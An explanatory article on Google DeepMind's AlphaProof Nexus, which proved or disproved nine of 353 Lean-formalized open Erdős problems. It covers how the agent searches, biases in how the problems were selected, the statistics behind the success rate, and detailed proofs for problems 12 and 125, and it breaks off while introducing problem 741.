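# Why AlphaProof Nexus solved only 9 of 353 open Erdős problems

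## What was run, and what "9 of 353" counts

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs using a large language model and Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported on 21 May 2026, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, that they had run it on 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and that it had proved or disproved nine (2.5%).

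The 353 are statements in Lean, and one problem can account for several of them. The nine solved statements come from seven problems, two of which are still open.

### The problems and the catalogue

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics and left many unanswered questions. He offered cash prizes for some of them, with larger prizes for those he thought harder or more important. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects the questions on a website with more than 1,200 entries, each with a number and a history. The site includes some questions that other people asked and Erdős liked and spread, so in practice an "Erdős problem" is a question with a number on Bloom's site. Adamczewski and Bloom counted 652 problems still open in August 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a later benchmark from the research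 group Epoch AI.

The entries vary widely. Number 508 is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians have worked on it for decades and know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Many other entries had been forgotten until the website revived them. Bloom has criticised using his catalogue as a measure of AI progress, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and how much effort has gone into solving them.

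### Writing a problem in Lean

A mathematician who wants a computer to check a proof has to write both the claim and the argument in a language that leaves no room for interpretation. A claim in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

The first line states that 2 divides n(n + 1) for every natural number n. The word `sorry` stands where the proof should go. Lean compiles the file but flags the gap, and a finished proof contains no `sorry`. To fill the gap, a person or a program writes tactics, small commands that break the goal into simpler goals. Lean assembles these tactics into a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks the term.

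Few Lean users work from bare axioms. Most build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so its contents determine what they can easily state. Mathlib already has most of what is needed to state a question about sets of whole numbers, but if a question depends on a notion Mathlib lacks, someone has to define it first.

The 353 statements came from Formal Conjectures, a repository of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains and anyone can add to. It went public in May 2025. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, give its size in autumn 2026 as 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open research conjectures, and the rest are solved problems, textbook facts and small tests of the definitions. The repository was smaller at the time of the DeepMind run. Its sources include Bloom's catalogue, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences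 (OEIS), Wikipedia's lists of conjectures and a notebook of unsolved problems in group theory.

Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read each contribution before it is added, but some errors still get through. A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem's intended meaning, and Firsching and colleagues count 291 that contributors have found and fixed. Sometimes the original wording is at fault. Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that no (k−2)th power of a prime divides. Read literally, the question has a trivial answer for some polynomials, because one fixed prime power may divide every value of f. Bloom's site now has a longer version that excludes such cases. A human reader would have assumed the missing condition, but a prover working in Lean has only the text of the statement and can "solve" the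 trivial version.

### How the agent searches

For each statement, the team gave AlphaProof Nexus a Lean file containing the claim, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Many Erdős problems are yes-or-no questions, and their statements in the repository also have a gap for the answer. The agent can edit only the parts of the file between special markers, so it cannot change the claim.

The team built several versions of the system and used the most elaborate one, the full-featured agent, for the whole run. This agent maintains a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files where some steps are proved and others still have the placeholder `sorry`. The population starts with only the input file. Several subagents, each running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, then work on the population in parallel, in sessions the team calls episodes.

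An episode begins when a controller program picks one sketch to improve and two more as inspiration. The model receives the problem, the chosen sketch with its plan in ordinary language, and notes on the subgoals that earlier attempts failed to close. Sometimes the controller adds a random instruction, such as to try something completely new. The model edits the file by search and replace. After each edit, Lean compiles the result and returns any errors, and the model edits again, up to 90 times in one episode.

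The model can also pass subgoals to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind prover that, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searches a tree of possible Lean steps and returns a proof, a disproof or nothing. A disproof is also useful, because it shows that the model's plan relies on a false step. The model can make up to five such queries per episode, and each search is short, typically 400 simulations (trial runs through the tree).

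When the model finishes, a sandbox check confirms that the original claim is intact. The system then extracts every remaining `sorry` and sends it to AlphaProof, or reuses the stored result if an earlier sketch already settled exactly the same subgoal. If AlphaProof closes all the gaps, the file goes to SafeVerify, a separate tool that compares the proof with the original theorem and checks for cheats such as an added axiom. The system ends the search when a proof passes, and adds sketches that still have gaps to the population.

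The awkward part of this design is deciding which unfinished sketches deserve more work. Lean can confirm that a sketch compiles, but it cannot tell a routine gap from one that hides the entire difficulty of the problem. The team therefore had a faster model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank sketches seven at a time, with instructions to prefer a plan whose gaps are technical over one that leaves the key insight to a `sorry`. From these rankings the system estimates a strength λ for each sketch and converts it into an Elo rating of the kind chess players have:

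Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ

A tenfold difference in strength thus corresponds to a 400-point difference in rating. Only the 64 highest-rated sketches can become parents of new ones. The controller rescales their ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus for sketches it has seldom picked. After 100 total picks, a sketch it has never picked gets a bonus of 0.2 × √100 = 2. That is more than the whole range of the rescaled ratings, so the controller soon picks a sketch that has just entered the top 64, even if its rating is relatively low.

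The agent worked on each statement until it had a verified proof or had used up its computing budget. The team later found that a basic agent could prove the same nine with the same language model and Lean, but without AlphaProof or a population of sketches.

### Where the 353 came from

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the agent on all the open Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures then contained, rather than picking promising ones. This makes the run valuable as evidence, because AI companies tend to announce the problems their systems solve and leave out the ones they fail to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". For this run, the denominator is known to be 353. Members of the team did search for suitable problems elsewhere in the project, and Aarhus University describes this search as part of the work of its mathematician Gergely Bérczi,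 a co-author. But that search could not bias the choice of problems for this run, which included every open Erdős statement available.

The repository's contributors still chose which problems to write in Lean. They overlapped with the team, since the AlphaProof Nexus paper shares five of its twenty authors with the Formal Conjectures paper. There is no sign that anyone chose problems for the repository with this run in mind. The contributors' habits matter more, and some raise the solve rate while others lower it.

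Problems that are easy to state in Lean usually involve basic notions that Mathlib already covers, and in those areas a prover also has more ready-made theorems to use. Tsoukalas and colleagues place their successes in such areas, including combinatorics and number theory. The 353 problems should therefore be easier for the agent than the catalogue as a whole. A sizeable part of the catalogue has no Lean statement, even among its best-known entries. When Bloom chose 65 of the most difficult and interesting open problems for the Epoch AI benchmark, 17 of them had no statement in Formal Conjectures. Contributors also try to include the simplest open variant of each conjecture, which adds some easier problems.

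Other factors make the pool harder. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards famous conjectures, which many people have already failed to settle. They also report that AlphaProof and other provers regularly attempt everything in the repository. When someone proves an open statement, the maintainers relabel it as solved, which removes it from the open pool. In 2025, for instance, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used a rival prover, Aristotle, to settle problem 124 from its repository statement. So some of the easiest problems had probably been removed before AlphaProof Nexus started. The net effect of these biases is hard to judge. The formalizability bias is probably the largest, because it determines whether a problem is included at all, but nobody has measured it.

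Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 statements include separate parts of multi-part problems, as well as variants of differing strength that contributors took from the commentary around a problem. A hard problem with three parts can therefore count as three failures. The statements come from at most 351 numbered problems, because problems 12 and 741 each supplied at least two, and the true number is probably a good deal lower. If the ratio among the solved cases (nine statements to seven problems) held throughout, it would be about 275. That estimate rests on only nine cases, so it serves below only to show how the solve rate would change.

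### Nine statements, seven problems

The table groups the nine statements by problem. The last column follows Adamczewski and Bloom's assessment, which carries some weight because Bloom decides which problems the catalogue lists as solved.

| Problem | Subject | Statements resolved | Standing of the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones | 2 | Open; two of three parts settled |
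| 26 | Numbers that have a divisor in a shifted copy of a given set | 1 | Resolved, through a weaker variant |
| 125 | Sums of numbers built from powers of 3 and powers of 4 | 1 | Resolved |
| 138 | Van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of one colour | 1 | Open; only a variant settled |
| 152 | Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members differ | 1 | Resolved |
| 741 | Splitting a set in two while the sums within each half stay plentiful | 2 | Marked solved, with a doubt about one part |
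| 846 | Infinite sets of points in the plane and lines through three of them | 1 | Resolved |

Adamczewski and Bloom regard four of the seven (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. For problem 26, the agent disproved Gérald Tenenbaum's weaker variant. This is a stronger result than disproving the original, because the original implies the variant and is therefore also false.

Problem 741 counts as a fifth if we go by its label on Bloom's site. The doubt is about the word "density", which means the long-run share of the whole numbers that a set contains. When that share doesn't settle to a limit, mathematicians have more than one way to define it, and the answer to part (i) depends on the definition.

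The remaining two problems, 138 and 12, are still open. In problem 138, the agent settled a side question that Erdős himself had asked. Bloom considered what remains important enough to include a question from the problem in the Epoch AI benchmark. In problem 12, the agent left a third part unsettled. ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, makes the widely repeated claim that two of the nine problems had been open for more than half a century. Aarhus University more accurately describes them as two questions from 1970. Both are parts of problem 12, so the two oldest successes belong to a single unfinished problem.

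Counting problems changes the success rate but doesn't make the nine Lean proofs less correct. DeepMind has published them, and anyone can run them through Lean. If we use 275 as a stand-in for the number of problems, the rate is 2.5% for the seven problems with some progress, 1.8% for the five that Bloom's site marks as solved, and 1.5% for the four clear resolutions. With the maximum of 351 problems, the rate for those four is 1.1%. All of these rates are below 3%, so the choice of unit cannot explain why the rate is so small. The choice matters more when comparing this run with another that counted differently.

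The headline figures have not changed since May. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 8 October 2026, and the EFE report on it again gives nine of 353. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, repeats that figure and adds that the system proved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures in a separate run.

The view of the results shifted over those months. In *KI in der Mathematik*, Science Media Center Germany gathered comments on the *Science* paper from three mathematicians, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026). Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, who does not work in the fields concerned, had the impression that some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer. He described others as partial, or as parallels to existing literature that no one had recognised as a route to a proof.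 He thought the paper was an interesting data point for May 2026 but clearly less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He also noted that AlphaProof Nexus is not publicly available. Outsiders can check the nine successes, but without access to the system they cannot rerun the 344 failures on it.

### The error bar on 2.5%

Nine is a small count, and a reader may want to know how far chance could have moved it. A standard tool is the Wilson interval, which gives a range for a proportion from the number of trials n and the observed share p:

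( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p = 9/353 = 0.0255, n = 353, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre is 0.0306 and the half-width is 0.0171, so the range is about 1.3% to 4.8%.

That range would estimate the solve rate for a larger pool only if the 353 problems had been drawn from it at random. The team instead took every statement available in Formal Conjectures, and the Erdős problems outside it differ from those inside in the very ways that affect a prover. The interval therefore does not apply to the rest of Bloom's catalogue, and still less to open problems in general. The formula also treats the 353 outcomes as independent, but parts of one problem can often be solved with related ideas, so the two successes on problem 12 can hardly be counted as independent.

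The interval is also a poor guide to how much the count would change if the same agent tried the same 353 statements again. Suppose that statement i has probability pᵢ of being solved in any one run, and that the outcomes are independent. The expected count is then the sum of the pᵢ, and its variance is the sum of pᵢ(1−pᵢ). If every statement had the same 2.5% chance, as the binomial model behind the Wilson formula assumes, the variance would be 353 × 0.0255 × 0.9745, or about 8.8, and the count would typically vary by about three either way. If instead nine statements each had a 90% chance and the other 344 had none, the expected count would be 8.1 and would typically vary by less than one.

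The truth must lie between these two cases, probably nearer the second because the problems are so unequal. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agents' searches vary a lot from run to run, so a second run might well fail on one of the nine or solve a problem that the first narrowly missed. A different choice of statements could easily have changed the success rate by more than that.

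## Problem 12: two parts solved, a third left open

Problem 12 concerns infinite sets of positive whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. In *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1970), Erdős and Sárközy named this property P and studied how large such a set can be. Bloom's catalogue takes three questions from their paper, and AlphaProof Nexus answered two of them.

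A finite set can have property P and still contain a third of the numbers up to some limit. The numbers from 8 to 12 are an example. If a, b and c are different numbers in this set and a is the smallest, then b + c is more than 2a. The sum is also at most 11 + 12 = 23, which is less than 3 × 8 and therefore less than 3a. Since b + c lies strictly between 2a and 3a, it is not a multiple of a.

An infinite set cannot stay that dense, because Erdős and Sárközy proved that its density must be zero. They also built a set that, at certain points, comes as close to positive density as one likes. It consists of blocks, where block i contains the numbers from yᵢ to just below 1.5yᵢ that leave remainder 1 on division by (2yᵢ₋₁)!, the product of all whole numbers up to 2yᵢ₋₁. The sum of two larger members of a's own block lies between 2a and 3a, as before. Members of later blocks leave remainder 1 on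 division by a, because a divides the factorial, so two of them together leave remainder 2. One later member plus some c from a's own block leaves the same remainder as c + 1, which lies between a and 2a. So a does not divide the sum in any of these cases.

The drawback is that the factorial forces each block to start enormously far beyond the last one, with no members in between. The only set Erdős and Sárközy had with a reasonable size at every scale was the squares of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 (9, 49, 121, 361 and so on). If such a prime divides a sum of two squares, it must divide both squares, which rules out the forbidden divisibility. There are about √N / log N of these squares up to N.

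### The three questions

Write A(N) for the number of members of A up to N. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation page for the problem in Formal Conjectures, has a separate Lean theorem for each question:

- Part (i): is there a set A with property P for which lim inf A(N)/√N > 0?
- Part (ii): is there a constant c > 0 such that every set with property P has A(N) < N^(1−c) for infinitely many N?
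- Part (iii): does the sum of 1/a over all members a converge for every set with property P?

The lim inf in part (i) means that, for some fixed δ > 0, A(N) is at least δ√N for every large enough N. Tsoukalas and colleagues write "infinitely often" in their summary table, but that would be a much easier question, because the 1970 blocks already exceed √N infinitely often. The Lean theorem their agent proved uses the lim inf.

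Erdős and Sárközy guessed that the answers to parts (ii) and (iii) were yes. For a similar case, sets in which no member is a sum of other members, Erdős had already shown that the reciprocals add up to less than 103 and that A(N) drops below N^(1−c) infinitely often.

### What mathematicians had found

Erdős asked repeatedly for something better than the squares of primes. In late papers he asked whether the nth member could be smaller than n². The best answer before 2026 came from Elsholtz and Planitzer (2016), in *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P*. They replaced squares of single primes with squares of products of k primes, all of the same type (remainder 3 on division by 4). Any fixed k gives only a moderate gain, so they combined the sets for different k. To keep these sets from interfering, they multiplied the members of each one by the fourth power of a prime reserved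 for that set. Up to a constant factor, their count is at least

√N / ( √(log N) · (log log N)² · (log log log N)² )

This was a large improvement on √N / log N, but it did not settle part (i). Every member of the set is a perfect square, and there are only √N perfect squares up to N. Settling part (i) with squares alone would require the set to contain a fixed share of the squares up to N.

Tomasz Schoen and Stephan Baier worked on upper bounds under the extra assumption that no two members share a factor. Elsholtz and Planitzer give Schoen's bound as 2N^(2/3) and Baier's as roughly 3N^(2/3) / log N. These bounds can hold only for infinitely many N, not for all large N. Keeping only the primes in the 1970 blocks gives a set in which no two members share a factor, but if the yᵢ grow fast enough, the count near the end of a block exceeds N^0.9. In January 2026, the Lean versions in the repository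 misformalized both bounds by stating them for all large N. This doesn't affect the three questions themselves, because the bounds are background results.

Erdős publicized the finite version more. He and Sárközy believed that the best possible choice in this version is the top third of the numbers up to n. *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy about sequences with no term* (2023) lists ten of his papers, from 1970 to 1996, that mention this version. In the last of his open-problem papers, he offered $100 for solving a slightly weaker form.

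### The agent's proof of part (i)

The agent's set also consists of blocks, but it uses one prime per block instead of a factorial. Every number in block i is a multiple of the ith odd prime and leaves remainder 1 on division by each smaller odd prime. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such numbers exist. If no two divisors share a prime factor, then for any choice of remainders, exactly one whole number below the product of the divisors leaves those remainders.

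| Block | Condition | Numbers that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiple of 3 | 3, 6, 9, … |
| 2 | Multiple of 5, remainder 1 for 3 | 10, 25, 40, … |
| 3 | Multiple of 7, remainder 1 for 3 and 5 | 91, 196, 301, … |

The agent starts its blocks much further out than these small numbers, but the remainders follow the same pattern.

Suppose a lies in the block with prime p, and at least one of b and c lies in a later block. A member of a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and a member of a's own block leaves remainder 0, so b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2. Since p is at least 3, p does not divide b + c, and neither does a, because a is a multiple of p.

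That leaves the case where a, b and c all lie in the same block. The agent confines block i to the range from Pᵢ to 1.1Pᵢ, so b + c is between 2Pᵢ and 2.2Pᵢ. The only multiple of a that could fall there is 2a. If b + c = 2a, then a is exactly halfway between b and c, and the three numbers form a three-term arithmetic progression, such as 1, 5, 9. To exclude this, the agent builds each block from a set that contains no such progression. It takes the whole numbers in binary and reads their digits in base 3:

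| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Read in base 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The numbers in the bottom row have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Doubling one of them gives a number with only the digits 0 and 2. Adding two different numbers from the row involves no carrying and gives a digit 1 wherever they differ, so the sum is never twice another number in the row. For example, 1 + 9 = 10, which is 101 in base 3, and half of 10 is 5, which is not in the row.

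Let f(y) be the number that y becomes under this rule, and let Vᵢ be the product of the first i odd primes. Block i then consists of the numbers

Pᵢ + Vᵢ f(y), for y = 0, 1, …, Xᵢ − 1

Adding multiples of Vᵢ leaves all the chosen remainders unchanged. Block i has Xᵢ members, where Xᵢ is √Pᵢ₊₁ rounded down. When N lies in the gap before block i + 1, the set therefore already has about √Pᵢ₊₁ members, which is at least about √N. When N lies inside block i, the previous block supplies about √Pᵢ members. Since N is then less than 2Pᵢ, the ratio A(N)/√N is at least about 1/√2. The lim inf of this ratio is therefore positive.

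The last step is to check that each narrow block can hold enough members. There are 2ᵏ binary numbers with up to k digits, and f sends them all below 3ᵏ. A range of length L therefore holds about L^0.63 of these values, since log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63. The proof requires slightly more than L^0.5, to allow for the factor Vᵢ and for the growth from one block to the next. The agent makes Pᵢ grow roughly like 3 to the power (i + 20)³, which keeps both allowances small enough.

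### Part (ii), and why it implies part (i)

The agent's answer to part (ii) is no, contrary to what Erdős and Sárközy expected. For every c > 0 it constructed a set with property P such that A(N) ≥ N^(1−c) for all large N. The blocks and primes work as in part (i), but the base-3 rule cannot give an exponent above 0.63. The agent therefore used a denser kind of progression-free set, which Felix Behrend discovered in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Surprise Computer Science Proof Stuns Mathematicians*, 2023).

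Behrend's construction starts with all the points in a high-dimensional space whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to m. Their squared distances from the origin take relatively few different values, so many of the points must lie on one sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so no point on the sphere is the midpoint of two others. The coordinates of each point on this sphere are then read as the digits of a number in base 2m + 1. Adding two such numbers involves no carrying, because no digit exceeds m. A three-term progression among the numbers would therefore make one point on the sphere the midpoint of two others, which is impossible.

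The agent uses about (k + 10)⁴ digits for block k. Numbers in the next block have only on the order of k³ more digits, which becomes negligible beside k⁴ as k grows. The loss from the gap between blocks, measured as a power of N, therefore shrinks.

An answer to part (ii) also answers part (i). With c = 1/4, for instance, A(N) is at least N^(3/4), far more than √N. The agent found several proofs of part (ii), and it proved both parts because the repository has a separate theorem for each. Two of the nine successes are therefore one result and a weaker consequence of it.

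### A simpler construction

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that a minor adjustment to the construction in the 1970 paper would answer both questions, which emerged after the team made the proofs public. They do not describe the adjustment, but one that works is to keep the wide blocks of Erdős and Sárközy and replace the factorial condition with the agent's condition on primes. Block i then contains every number from Pᵢ to just below 1.5Pᵢ that is a multiple of the ith odd prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by each smaller odd prime. The starting points can be Pᵢ = 2^(i⁴).

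The remainder argument covers numbers from different blocks exactly as before. Within one block, b and c are both larger than a, so b + c is more than 2a. It is also less than 3Pᵢ, which is at most 3a. As with the numbers from 8 to 12, a cannot divide b + c because the sum lies strictly between 2a and 3a.

The set is also large enough. Block i has about Pᵢ / 2Vᵢ members, and Vᵢ is at most 2^(O(i²)). The count is lowest relative to N around the start of block i + 1, where N is about 2^((i+1)⁴) and the set already has at least 2^(i⁴ − Ci²) members for some constant C. The ratio of these two exponents tends to 1 as i grows. So for every ε > 0, A(N) ≥ N^(1−ε) once N is large enough, and this single set settles both parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues also state their theorem for a single set, but the written proof builds a different set for each c, which is still enough to answer part (ii).

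Neither this argument nor the agent's needs a progression-free set. Once the agent had narrowed the same-block case to b + c = 2a, it could have stopped, because two numbers larger than a cannot add up to 2a. Progressions do matter in the version of the problem where no member may divide the sum of *any* two others, larger or smaller. Erdős and Sárközy began with that version, saw that it reduced to an older problem about progressions, and changed the condition, which removed the difficulty that the agent later brought back.

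The Lean proofs are still correct despite the extra step, but it makes them less impressive as mathematics. Tsoukalas and colleagues use part (i) as their example of a proof that combines distinct mathematical arguments, and the more elaborate of those arguments is unnecessary.

### Difficulty and attention

Both answers have a proof of about half a page that uses tools Erdős and Sárközy had in 1970 and starts from their own paper. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) attributed the open status of the problems they settled in an earlier sweep of the catalogue to "obscurity rather than difficulty". That explanation only partly fits Problem 12, because Schoen, Baier, and Elsholtz and Planitzer had all published on infinite sets with property P. Elsholtz and Planitzer were also trying to improve the lower bound that part (i) is about.

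Elsholtz and Planitzer stayed with perfect squares, as in the 1970 example, and so could never get past √N. Schoen and Baier assumed that no two members share a factor, whereas in the successful sets all the members of a block share a prime. Only a few people had worked on the problem, and they had given little attention to the block construction.

A short proof can also be hard to find. Adamczewski and Bloom write that even a famously difficult open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models, with 100 attempts at each statement, and neither model proved part (i) or part (ii). This is some evidence that finding the proof took more than persistence. The two answers probably required a competent search where specialists had not looked much, rather than a new idea.

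### The open third part

The density theorem of 1970 does not settle part (iii), because a set can have density zero and still have reciprocals with an infinite sum, as the primes do. A large count, such as A(N) ≥ N^(1−ε), does not settle it either. A set with N / (log N)² members up to every large N satisfies that bound, yet its reciprocals have a finite sum.

The simpler construction fails here because of the factor Vᵢ. Block i contains about one in Vᵢ of the numbers in its range, and the reciprocals of all the numbers from P to 1.5P add up to about 0.4, so the block contributes about 0.4/Vᵢ. The series 1/3 + 1/15 + 1/105 + … adds up to only about 0.41, so the total is finite. The factor did not matter for part (ii), because it is tiny compared with any fixed power of N.

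Relaxing the condition on the primes does not make the sum infinite. Later members need not all leave remainder 1 when divided by p. They can leave any remainder from 1 to (p − 1)/2, since two of these never add up to a multiple of p. No larger set of remainders works, because 0 is excluded and only one of each pair r and p − r can be allowed. Each earlier prime therefore removes more than half of the available numbers from every later block, so the contributions shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum is finite. A set with an infinite sum, if one exists, must avoid the forbidden divisibility in some other way. Showing that none exists would require a proof covering every set with property P.

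The statement of part (iii) was already in Formal Conjectures in January 2026, shortly before the run, so it is among the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe it as open and apparently difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom also list problem 12 as open in their paper on the August 2026 benchmark, although Bloom did not choose it for the benchmark. OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October. Epoch AI credits that release with solving many of the benchmark's problems, but its list does not cover problem 12.

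## Problems 125 and 741: when the meaning of "density" was unclear

Erdős and Sárközy stated problem 12 in terms of exact counts. Problems 125 and 741 instead ask whether certain sets have "positive density", a phrase with more than one meaning. AlphaProof Nexus first settled problem 125 and one part of problem 741 under the most literal reading of that phrase. The wording of both questions then changed, and the agent had to prove the new versions.

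Three meanings matter here. Each concerns the share of the whole numbers below N that belong to a set, as N grows.

- The set has positive natural density if the share settles to a limit above zero.
- It has positive lower density if the share eventually stays above some fixed level greater than zero.
- It has positive upper density if the share keeps returning above some such level, however far it falls in between.

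The numbers with an odd number of digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999 and so on) show the difference. They make up about 91% of the numbers below 1,000, 9% of those below 10,000 and 91% of those below 100,000. The share never approaches a single value, so this set has no natural density, but its lower and upper densities are both positive.

### Problem 125: more than enough pairs

Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. The agent also used this set in problem 12. Let B be the set of whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The sumset A + B consists of every sum of a member of A and a member of B. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked in 1996 whether A + B has positive density. Erdős conjectured that it does, according to *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (Hasler and Melfi, 2024).

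Counting suggests he was right. A has about N^0.63 members below N, as in problem 12, and B has about N^0.5, so they form about N^1.13 pairs, more than enough to cover all the numbers up to N. Below one million, A has 8,192 members and B has 1,024. Their roughly 8.4 million pairs all have sums below 1.15 million, an average of about seven pairs per number.

But many pairs can have the same sum while other numbers get none. Burr and his co-authors also asked about other collections of bases that pass this counting test, and Giuseppe Melfi found that the bases 3, 9 and 81 pass it even though their sums miss almost all numbers. The powers below 81 are 1, 3, 9 and 27 in base 3, 1 and 9 in base 9, and 1 in base 81. Including or leaving out each of these seven powers gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which is more than 81. However, 1 appears three times and 9 twice, so a sum can contain up to three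 1s, one 3, two 9s and one 27, which allows at most 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 different totals. Each time N grows by a factor of 81, the number of totals grows by a factor of at most 48, so the share of numbers covered tends to zero.

Apart from 1, no power of 3 is also a power of 4, so this kind of overlap cannot occur in problem 125. Before 2026 the evidence was mixed. primereboot's *Problem #125*, a copy of Bloom's entry from January 2026, lists the results. Melfi showed in 2001 that A + B has at least about x^0.965 members up to x. Hasler and Melfi raised the exponent to 0.9777, but any exponent below 1 is compatible with a density of zero. They also showed that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.696.

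### How the gaps multiply

The agent proved that the lower density is zero, starting from gaps in the sumset. The first gap contains 62 and 63. According to the OEIS entry for the missing numbers, 61 is the sum of 1, 3, 9 and 27 (powers of 3) and 1, 4 and 16 (powers of 4). The next power is 64, so no sum equals 62 or 63.

The gaps are wide when a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. If we use only smaller powers, a member of A is at most 121 and a member of B is at most 85, so their sum is at most 206. If we use 243, 256 or any larger power, the sum is at least 243. All 36 numbers from 207 to 242 are therefore missing.

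A single gap near each such coincidence would still leave most numbers covered. The agent showed that the same gap also recurs throughout the larger numbers. Suppose 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are nearly equal, with 3ᵏ the smaller, and write M for 3ᵏ. Split off the last k base-3 digits of a member a of A, so that a = 3ᵏa′ + a″. The front part a′ is again a member of A. The tail a″ is at most about M/2, because all its digits are 0 or 1. In the same way, b = 4ᵐb′ + b″, where b′ is in B and b″ is at most about M/3. Adding the two gives

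a + b = M(a′ + b′) + (4ᵐ − 3ᵏ)b′ + a″ + b″

Let y = a′ + b′, which is a smaller member of A + B. If the term with 4ᵐ − 3ᵏ is negligible, the remaining terms add up to at most about M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6. The sum then lies in the first five-sixths of the interval from My to M(y + 1), so the last sixth contains no members of A + B. If y is not in A + B, the whole interval contains none. So the share of numbers below MN that belong to A + B is at most about five-sixths of the share below N. The argument is the same, with the roles swapped, when 4ᵐ is the smaller power.

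The mismatch between the powers is negligible only if they are close enough for the chosen N, since b′ can be nearly as large as N. Such powers exist because log 4 / log 3 is irrational, so the ratio of 4ᵐ to 3ᵏ can be made arbitrarily close to 1. For example, 3⁵³ and 4⁴² differ by about 0.2%. The agent fixes N, finds a close enough pair of powers, moves up to MN and repeats the argument with a closer pair. After r rounds the share is at most about (5/6)ʳ, which is below 1% after 26 rounds. Two rounds give 0.694, slightly better than Hasler and Melfi's bound.

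The proof works with any fixed factor below 1. Tsoukalas and colleagues use 0.99 in their written version, while Korbonits (2026), in *Who Verifies the Verifier*, describes the same argument with 11/12. The value 5/6 comes from 1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1). The corresponding sum appears in the neighbouring problem 124, where Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* requires the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d to be at least 1. When it is, the small powers add up to enough to close gaps of this kind, and every large number is a sum of the required form.

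The proof controls the share only at the special values of N that it constructs, which are very far apart. Between them, the share might rise again. Commenters on Bloom's site pointed out that this leaves open whether A + B has natural density zero or has positive upper density and no natural density.

### How the agent split the hard step

Tsoukalas and colleagues publish a condensed log of the episode that produced a proof for problem 125. The model had to improve a sketch that stated that the lower density was positive, with a `sorry` in place of the entire proof. One of the earlier attempts shown to the model stated the opposite, and AlphaProof had proved three of its five subgoals.

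After about five minutes of reasoning, the model changed the answer in the file to "no" and wrote four lemmas (intermediate claims). Three gave bounds on the sizes of A, B and their sumset. The fourth was that the lower density of A + B is zero, which restates the whole problem. AlphaProof ran for ten minutes and proved the three bounds but not the fourth lemma.

The model then judged that this lemma was too large to prove in one piece and divided the work into three:

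- There are powers 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ whose ratio is as close to 1 as required.
- At such a pair of scales, the sumset has a gap.
- The lower density is therefore zero.

After several more edits, AlphaProof proved all three in two minutes and forty seconds. Lean accepted the complete file.

In this episode Gemini supplied the main idea of the proof, which is contained in the three lemmas, and AlphaProof supplied the details. AlphaProof did not need a longer search to get past the failed lemma, since its second call took about a quarter as long as its first. This was a single successful episode, though, and it began with material from earlier episodes. Problem 125 was one of the two statements on which the full-featured agent clearly outperformed the basic agent in later comparisons.

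### Problem 741, part (ii): one number that the sums depend on

Problem 741, from Burr and Erdős, is about dividing a set in two. A set A is a basis of order 2 if every whole number is a sum of two members of A (the Lean statement also allows 0 as one of the two). The question in part (ii) is whether there is such a basis for which no division into A₁ and A₂ gives both A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ bounded gaps. primereboot's *Problem #741*, another copy from Bloom's site, records that Erdős thought he could construct such a basis.

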